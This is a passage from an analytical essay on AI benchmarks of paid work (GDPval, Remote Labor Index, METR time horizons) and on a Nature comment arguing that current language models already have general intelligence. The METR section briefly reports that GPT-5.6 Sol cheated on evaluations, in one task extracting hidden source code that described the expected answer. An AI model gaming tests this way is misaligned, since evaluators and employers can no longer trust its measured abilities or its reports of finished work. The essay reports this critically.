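An expert takes 404 minutes on average to complete a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task and has a win rate of 39%. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

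| Model | Win rate | Speed compared with an expert, no checking | Speed with one try, review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

Using GPT-4o this way would have slowed the expert down. At GPT-5's speed, the method saves time only if the win rate exceeds about 28%, and a 50% win rate would cut the time by about 22%. The formula may underestimate the savings, since an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake.

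All this makes 50% less impressive than it first seems, but the human standard is very high, because each professional works only in his or her own field while the same model has to compete in all 44. A score of 47.6% is therefore strong evidence of breadth compared with a typical adult, though the model still falls short of a composite of experts.

### How bad the failures were

Work that loses a comparison may still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing work and asked them how serious each failure was.

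| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | about 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |
| Actually better than the professional's | about 23% |

If 61% of comparisons ended without a win for GPT-5, these ratings suggest that up to 18% of all its work was unfit for use and up to 2% was catastrophic. Employers in medicine or law would find one catastrophe in 50 tasks hard to accept, even if the other 49 were excellent. But the experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work this way, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5 made such mistakes more often than people do.

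### How far the graders agreed

The last row of that table shows that experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 71%, compared with 50% for two people choosing by coin toss.

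Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50%, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose there are no ties, one of the two pieces is always really better, and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 71% when *q* is about 82%. If the AI's work is really better in a share *p* of comparisons, it wins a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of them.

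| Share in which the AI's work is really better | Share the AI wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 82% |

On these assumptions, GPT-5's 39% would mean that its work was better than the professional's only about a third of the time, and a model whose work was always better would win just 82% of comparisons. The assumptions are rough, and they clearly fail for GPT-4o, whose 12.5% is below the formula's minimum. Graders agree more about weak models because their work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some disagreement may also be a matter of taste, with neither piece really better.

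The grading was also not completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they acknowledge that some graders may have guessed the source.

### Tasks without clients, colleagues or second drafts

GDPval is limited as evidence for AGI mainly because someone has done part of the job before the model starts. The request specifies what to produce, and the files contain the necessary information. Graders considered 89% of the 220 tasks well specified. In an ordinary job, people often have to find out what the problem is, whom to ask, and which information is out of date.

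Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. They ran this test on an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the main results. No professionals did the shortened tasks, so it is also hard to say how much of the drop reflects a weakness of the model. A person given the shortened requests might do worse too, although an experienced one could fill in many of the gaps.

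The model also submits its work once, without receiving a client's feedback or having to apply it to later work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require talking to other people, a company's own software, private personal data, or extensive unwritten knowledge. They also found that models did best on tasks of up to two hours and got steadily worse as tasks became longer. GDPval therefore tests very little of the on-the-job learning that Nilsson wanted.

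OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges most of this. It calls GDPval an early step and says that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written down". It gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write. OpenAI plans later versions with more interaction, more ambiguity and more occupations. It argues for measuring capability now instead of waiting for economic data, because major technologies have often taken more than a decade to spread. That is a good reason to run such a test, but the test still covers only part of a job.

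### A developer as examiner

OpenAI chose the occupations, paid the experts, and sells some of the models it tested. Aguilera Briones argues that a company's interest in the verdict makes its criterion less suitable as a public standard, though not false. OpenAI left out physical work and conversation, for example, which include much of what language models do badly.

There are some reasons to trust the results. A competitor's model came first, which would be surprising if OpenAI had designed the test to favor its own. Outsiders can inspect the published tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

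Repeating the test independently is harder because expert grading is slow and expensive. OpenAI offers an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agree with each other. But it agrees with experts less often when grading OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own answers. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, so a score from an automated grader deserves less weight than one from professionals.

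### A broader and cheaper test

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduces EconEvals, a set of tests meant to remove some of these limits. GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations, while EconEvals includes requests for all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. Wan and colleagues used real chatbot conversations where they could and generated the rest of the requests with a language model. They estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, and they publish all their data.

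EconEvals still has the limits that matter most for AGI. The software that generates requests checks that each one contains all the information needed to answer it, so the tasks are still specified in advance. There are no colleagues, and no client returns the work for correction. EconEvals also drops the comparison with professionals. A language model grades each answer by comparing it with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, so the results can show which model is better at a kind of work, but not whether any of them is as good as a person. Wan and colleagues themselves consider GDPval's tasks better in quality, because they involve using tools and producing finished work.

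The two tests rank models in a similar order. Within an occupation, the rank correlation between their scores averages 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that the cheap test measures part of what the expensive one does.

Wan and colleagues also had a language model act as a worker, break each task into steps, and estimate how much time a chatbot would save. It estimated that in 47% of occupations, a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. The most common obstacle elsewhere was physical work, but live interaction, privacy rules and companies' own software also prevented savings on many tasks. GDPval leaves out all of these obstacles, so a model could score very high on it without overcoming any of them.

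## The Remote Labor Index: whole projects, and the step to whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, released the index in October 2025, a month after GDPval. GDPval's tasks usually require a single piece of work, but an RLI project may call for a playable game, or for floor plans together with realistic images of the finished rooms. One missing part can ruin the whole delivery.

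### Where the projects came from

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a site's place in search results), or produce results that are hard to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They hired freelancers in the other 43 categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork.

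After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some work from outside Upwork, Mazeika and colleagues had 240 projects in 23 categories. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording that the client supplies.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
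| Professional's time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Price | $200 | $633 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The 240 projects cost $143,991 in total.

### How graders decide whether a client would accept the work

Three evaluators judge each project independently. Each reads the brief, opens the AI's files and the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. To pass, the AI's work must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's does. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

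Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. They switched to an overall judgement. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators knew which work was the professional's, so any prejudice against machines could lower the score. On average, the evaluators spent 11 minutes on each project, while GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison.

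The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every AI delivery failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues provided a better safeguard against accepting bad work by auditing every AI delivery that evaluators had marked as successful, but this doesn't guard against rejecting good work.

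Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the projects. The researchers keep the other 230 private so that developers can't train models on them. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates the test "Not enough info" in the *Remote Labor Index* entry of its benchmark catalogue.

### The automation rate from 2025 to 2026

| System | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
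| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early to mid-2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which fit a total of 240 projects, although Mazeika and colleagues describe the private 230 as the test set. At launch the best system, an agent called Manus, passed only four more projects than the worst. The projects Manus passed were cheaper than average. They were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, which is about half its score by number of projects.

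The best rate has risen about sixfold since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July figures, and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranks Fable 5 first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a slightly higher early figure of 16.1%. The leaderboard omits GPT-6 Astra and later versions of Fable, so the best systems at the end of 2026 may do better. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20% because of sampling error alone.

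Some of the rise comes from better harnesses. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. In the July tests the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Each model had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published a test of the old models in the new harness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

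The budget also affects whether the work makes economic sense. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded in 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $950, well above the mean project price of $633. The real figure is lower because most projects finished below the limit, but someone would still have to sort the successes from the failures.

### Why most projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons that evaluators gave in about 400 launch evaluations. One delivery could have several faults.

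| Fault | Share of AI deliveries |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Anyone who opened the files would notice many of these faults. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the systems' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant watching, listening or playing. The systems tested at launch did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

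The faults in 2026 are often subtler. Fable 5 produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but its prongs were crudely rounded and a jeweller wouldn't accept them. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model with a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good because it came from an image generator, and a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

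### Why the score was so far below GDPval's

GPT-5 took both tests. It scored about 39% on GDPval but passed only 1.7% of RLI projects.

Differences in the kind of work probably explain much of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web research, which suit a model trained on text. The RLI includes much more design, video, architecture and audio work. Its projects also require a complete set of working files, so a good draft with a missing part fails.

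The projects are longer too, with a mean of 29 hours against GDPval's seven, but length doesn't seem to be the main reason. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken people and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

Differences in grading also contribute to the gap between the scores. GDPval's graders often disagree, and disagreement pulls a low score up towards 50%. In the RLI, at least two of three graders have to accept the work, and the researchers then audit the successes. Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't say how many points each accounts for. But the two scores are compatible, and we can't infer from either one alone what share of work GPT-5 could do.

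### Twenty steps in a row

A job can be harder than its parts even when each part is easy. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model does each one acceptably 90% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. The probability that all 20 are acceptable is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

This model would score 90% on a test of single steps, but it would finish only 12% of projects without a bad step. To finish half of them, it would have to get each step right 96.6% of the time, and to finish nine in ten, about 99.5%.

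Signal65, a firm of industry analysts, found a similar effect on a smaller scale. The best model it had measured completed 98.6% of single tasks but about 90% of five-step workflows for IT staff. Five independent steps with a 98.6% success rate each would give 93%, and extra steps for retrieving information account for the rest of the drop.

People also make mistakes in single steps, but they notice and fix many of them. Suppose someone checks each step, never rejects good work, and catches a share *c* of the bad steps. The model gets one more try at each caught step, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × *c* × 0.9.

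| Share of bad steps caught | Each step succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 94.5% | 32% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

Checking can therefore turn a nearly useless worker into a fairly good one without any change to the model. This works only if the checker can see the fault and the second try has a real chance of succeeding. For example, a model that can't tell from the audio whether the music fits the video will fail again however often someone sends the work back.

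An AI checker may also miss the same faults that the AI worker missed. The Center for AI Safety says its critic agent improved the results in July. But the automated judge that the center built to replace human evaluators accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn of this kind of false confidence and argue that people's capacity to check AI agents' work will be the limit on what the agents contribute.

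The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If all of a model's bad steps fell in the same tenth of projects, it would finish the other 90%. The RLI results suggest similar clustering. Longer projects presumably have more steps, so independent errors should make them fail more often, but they don't. The Center for AI Safety explains that models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while they finish some drawing or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Success seems to depend more on whether a project contains a kind of step the model can't do than on how many steps it has.

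### METR's time horizons

METR measures how AI systems' success changes with the length of a task. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A task's length is the time it takes people, rather than the time the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon, where it succeeds in 80% of attempts, is shorter.

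The 20-step calculation shows roughly how far apart the two might be. If every hour of human work carries the same risk of a fatal error, a model with a 50% horizon of *H* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5^(*t*/*H*). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of about 0.32 × *H*. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. METR estimates its horizons from test results, not this formula, but the formula shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't make a model a reliable employee.

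METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Cheating created a second problem. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated its attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A scoring program might count that as finished work even though an employer would not.

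METR published new results in November, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the models continued to improve exponentially in some areas but were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

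In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that even the original horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice, citing figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He says that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He acknowledges that he has little or no data from Anthropic. The RLI raises a more basic difficulty, because time horizons rest on the assumption that models fail more often on longer tasks. If success doesn't fall with length across freelance work in general, there is no single length at which a model starts to fail, and a horizon measured on software tasks gives us little information about video editing or architecture.

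### From projects to jobs

Even a perfect score on the RLI would leave much of what employees do untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The briefs and files came from the professional who had already finished the job, so they contained enough information to complete it. In ordinary freelance work, part of the skill is finding out that the client wants something different from what they first asked for.

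The RLI also excludes some work that models might have done well, such as back-end programming. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach the same general conclusion about the RLI, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

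Brand and Burnham's employer, Epoch AI, has also tested whether models could automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the institute gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate Epoch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes tests of six newer models, and again none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research institute can't represent the economy, but its jobs consist largely of reading, writing and programming, so they should suit language models better than most.

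Scores on other tests of professional work vary widely. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in November in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best scored 12%. On *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which sells training data, the best model passes 45.9% of tasks. These scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the pass mark, so they are more useful for tracking progress on one test than for estimating what share of all work AI can do.

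The progress seems broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. This is evidence against the idea that developers are only adding one narrow skill after another, at least for text-based work.

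A low RLI score is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it may appear. The projects call for animators, architects, sound engineers and data analysts, and no single person could do them all to a professional standard. Mazeika and colleagues say they compare AI with the combined skills of a whole labour market, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with one well-educated adult. Nobody has asked such an adult to attempt all 240 projects with the same software and a day for each. Most people would probably pass few of the 3D modelling projects but notice that an eight-second video was too short.

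### What "most economically valuable work" would require

To count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, systems must outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used descriptions of occupations to estimate that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages.

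Suppose that a system could do every one of those jobs perfectly but nothing else. Measured by jobs or by wages, it would still fall short of half. It could reach "most" in two ways:

- **Leave out physical work.** If only work that people can do at a computer counts, the system would do nearly all of it. The Charter doesn't mention this restriction, although METR includes it in its own definition of AGI.
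- **Count tasks inside other jobs.** A nurse writes notes and a builder prepares estimates. The system needs another 4 percentage points of wages from jobs that earn the remaining 54%, so it would pass the halfway mark once it could do more than about 7% of the work in those jobs, measured by pay. Measured by number of jobs, it would need about 21%.

The second way makes the threshold much easier to reach, but it changes the claim. A system that does 7% of a nurse's work hasn't replaced any nurses, and someone still has to combine its part with the rest.

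What counts as "most work" can also change as machines improve. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people could learn other jobs, which the calculator couldn't do. An AI system that could do only today's remote jobs might also be unable to learn new ones. But Mazeika and colleagues expect that a system able to do all of today's remote jobs, without merely being fitted to the test, would have many of the general skills people use to learn new work. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presents the rise in RLI scores in the newsletter *Import AI 464* as a contest between the growth of AI's abilities and the growth of what people do comparatively well. The Charter's wording therefore sets an odd requirement for intelligence, since a system must keep winning that contest to remain AGI.

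### Capability and deployment

If AI could already do most work, we might expect to see its effects in the economy. The evidence so far is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer did, and that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. These figures measure spending and use, including use that has nothing to do with work.

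Wan and colleagues report that several studies of particular workplaces find clear gains in output per worker and a few find none, while the evidence for whole economies is fairly muted. The forecasts they cite differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will add roughly 0.9 to 1.6% to GDP over a decade, while Dario Amodei thinks it could make GDP grow by 10 to 20% every year.

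Employment data are hard to interpret too. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US workers. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to avoid hiring without announcing any cuts, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

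The effects of what the RLI measures should appear first in freelancing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. This fits a market in which clients pay people to work with AI on bigger projects. But it doesn't show that AI caused the budgets to grow, because clients with big projects may be more likely to mention AI. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer.

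Firms have many reasons not to use a system that works, so slow adoption doesn't refute a claim about capability. Wan and colleagues found that people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where they estimated a chatbot would save substantial time. Privacy rules and in-house software are obstacles, and firms also have to reorganise work, decide who is liable for mistakes, and pay someone to check the results. But the 79% depends on estimates by a language model that played the part of a worker. If those estimates are too optimistic, some people may be avoiding AI because they tried it and it didn't help.

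High revenue doesn't prove capability either. If 10 million workers each had a $100 monthly subscription, a developer would earn $12 billion a year, even if those workers used the model only to draft emails and did the rest of their jobs themselves. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products did things people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Such products can earn a lot while a person remains responsible for every result. Revenue would be better evidence if it came from customers who paid only for finished projects, with no person checking the work before they received it.

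## The Nature article of February 2026 that says AGI has arrived

Tests of paid work measure what a machine can deliver to a client. In February 2026, four researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that general intelligence is different from this ability, and that today's language models already have it. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing test) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is a Comment, *Nature*'s name for an opinion piece.

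Erika Johnson writes in an account for the University of California that the four think industry has distorted the question. They argue that business leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual human. They think speed, efficiency and profit may result from general intelligence but are not part of it.

### The argument in five steps

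1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists in enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing strongly in those domains rather than superficially.
3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind, or superintelligence (abilities beyond those of any human).
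4. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads to check that they understand.
5. If we make the same inference about current models, the answer is yes.

Step 1 is an assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny that even humans have general intelligence, but set that view aside. Chen's summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who thinks the human mind is only a large collection of specialized abilities could accept the other steps and conclude that neither people nor models have general intelligence.

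Step 2 requires less than the article's own definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". A model might be strong in all five listed domains and still lack other abilities, such as remembering last month's conversations. It would then have the breadth and depth that step 2 requires, but whether it could do "almost all" cognitive tasks would depend on how many such gaps it had. The article argues that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. That is fair, but it means that the hard cases depend on how one interprets "enough" in step 2.

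### Three tiers of evidence

No single test is decisive for Chen and colleagues. They let evidence accumulate in three tiers, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | Evidence required | Do current models meet it, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
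| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few humans meet it either |

Few people would deny that current models meet the lowest tier. The San Diego games showed that a good score on that tier is only loosely tied to intelligence, so the argument depends mainly on the expert tier. The evidence within that tier is strongest for olympiads and PhD-level problems, where somebody can check the answer, and weaker for practical reasoning. In the first half of 2026, the system with the best published score on the Remote Labor Index completed about 4% of the freelance projects, although most individual people would also have failed most of them.

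The breadth also has to belong to one system. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter doubts that "an LLM" is a single thing, because the developer decides where GPT-4 ends and GPT-5 begins, and each conversation runs separately. This seems too sceptical, since every conversation with a given model uses the same parameters, and we can attribute the abilities to those. But another commenter mentions that it was an "enhanced" version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If one version reaches that standard and a different one gives the legal advice, nobody has shown that either can do both.

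### Parrots and new problems

According to the "stochastic parrot" objection, models only recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it, so they must fail on truly new problems. The olympiad results count against this, because the organisers set new problems every year. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the models' lack of revolutionary discoveries as a failure, since hardly any human makes one.

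Several commenters at Leiter Reports state the objection in statistical terms, saying that models can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. One thinks a model could easily write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but could not have produced "Eleanor Rigby".

Another commenter answers that the distinction is very hard to apply when each example has many features, because then almost everything new counts as extrapolation. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a new example counts as interpolation if each of its features falls within the range seen in training. With *n* training examples and one feature, the new value is the highest or lowest of all *n* + 1 values with probability 2/(*n* + 1). If there are *d* independent features, the probability that the new example is within range on all of them is

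((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))^*d*

For 1,000 training examples, this gives 98% with 10 features, 14% with 1,000 features, and about 1 in 485 million with 10,000. Features of real text are not independent, which weakens the effect. Still, anyone who says models can't extrapolate has to say what would count as extrapolation before the claim can be tested.

Research mathematics is a natural place to look for novelty, but early results were less impressive than the announcements. A January 2026 paper on Erdős problems (questions left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős), which a commenter quotes, says that four earlier AI-assisted solutions were already in the literature. The right expert could easily have solved any of the problems that the paper's own AI system answered. This shows that the models were not yet doing what the best mathematicians do, though the argument in Nature doesn't depend on their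 doing so. A student who solved a problem she thought was open would still have worked it out for herself even if someone had solved it in 1981, but a model's training data may have included the 1981 solution.

### World models

Critics also say that language models have no world model, an internal representation of the physical world, and so can't really understand it. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this definition, a language model has a world model if it can predict what would happen if someone tipped over a glass of water.

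This makes it easy to test for a world model, but it defines having one as giving the right answers. Ali Hasan, commenting on the philosophy news site Daily Nous under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which the article does not address. Searle imagined a person who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. If the rules were good enough, the person would also answer questions about tipped glasses correctly.

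Even on the article's own definition, the evidence is mixed. A commenter at Leiter Reports describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thinks this was an engineering problem, because developers had trained the image system separately and joined it to the language model afterwards. He expected models to pass within one to three years. If he is right, the possum drawing was a poor test of whether a language model can represent the world. The test still showed that a system could describe an ear correctly and fail to find one in its own picture.

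### Bodies

Chen and colleagues argue that people show an anthropocentric bias when they require AI to have a body, because they don't require this of anything else. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, but his intelligence was undiminished.

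Hawking could walk and speak normally until he was a young man, so his case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a mind could acquire it without ever having had a body. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, adds that many people who think bodies matter don't mean only human bodies. They think a generally intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. A language model in a good harness gets some feedback of this kind without a body, for example when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

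Daniel Story pointed out that the article's starting definition measures a machine by the cognitive tasks humans can do, so it is odd to call the critics anthropocentric for mentioning one of those tasks. If motor control is among our core cognitive abilities, an alien without a body might be intelligent but would not be an AGI under that definition.

Chen and colleagues could say that motor control isn't cognitive, and they come close to this when they separate motor capabilities from general intelligence. But the two are hard to separate, because someone who carries a sofa round a bend in the stairs is reasoning about space as well as moving. They could instead rely on the word "almost" and treat physical skill as a permitted exception. But they also excuse models from setting their own goals and from learning quickly, and "almost all" allows only a limited number of exceptions. It would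 be cleaner to drop the definition by human tasks and keep step 2. They would then be claiming that models have broad and deep abilities, which is easier to defend and less surprising.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that an individual person is the wrong standard for AI because human intelligence is social and collective as well as embodied. They mainly dispute claims that AI is about to surpass us. Their argument is less effective against the Nature article, because we do call individuals intelligent, and a language model has also learned from the writing of a great many people.

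### Goals

The article concedes that today's models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers every question accurately but speaks only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

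Conner thinks this overlooks the serious position that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. A commenter at Leiter Reports gives a reason for that position: in an open-ended situation nobody has said what the task is, so a system that waits for instructions relies on its user to decide what is worth doing. On this argument, the "general" part of the intelligence belongs to the user.

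The objection combines the ability to want something without being asked with the ability to work out what needs doing when a request is vague. The oracle example seems a good answer on the first, since a translator who accepts only commissions is no less intelligent for it. It doesn't address the second, because people who consult an oracle have already formulated the question. GPT-5 showed a lack of this second ability when it did worse on GDPval after researchers shortened the requests and left it to find the missing context.

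Newer systems do some of this work. Another commenter notes that reasoning models set themselves subgoals and return to them when an approach fails. He considers the lack of independent goals a product choice, since no company wants to sell a system that develops unpredictable intentions. If he is right, the lack of such goals is poor evidence about what the technology can do.

### Learning from few examples

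A language model needs enormous amounts of text to learn a concept that a child learns from a few examples. Chen and colleagues answer that a slow learner can become as able as a fast one. For example, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The two are equal at chess, but if they kept getting new games to learn, the slow learner would master four in forty years and the fast learner would master forty. If general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar things, the fast learner has more of it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning skills, so on his definition the reply leaves out what is in dispute.

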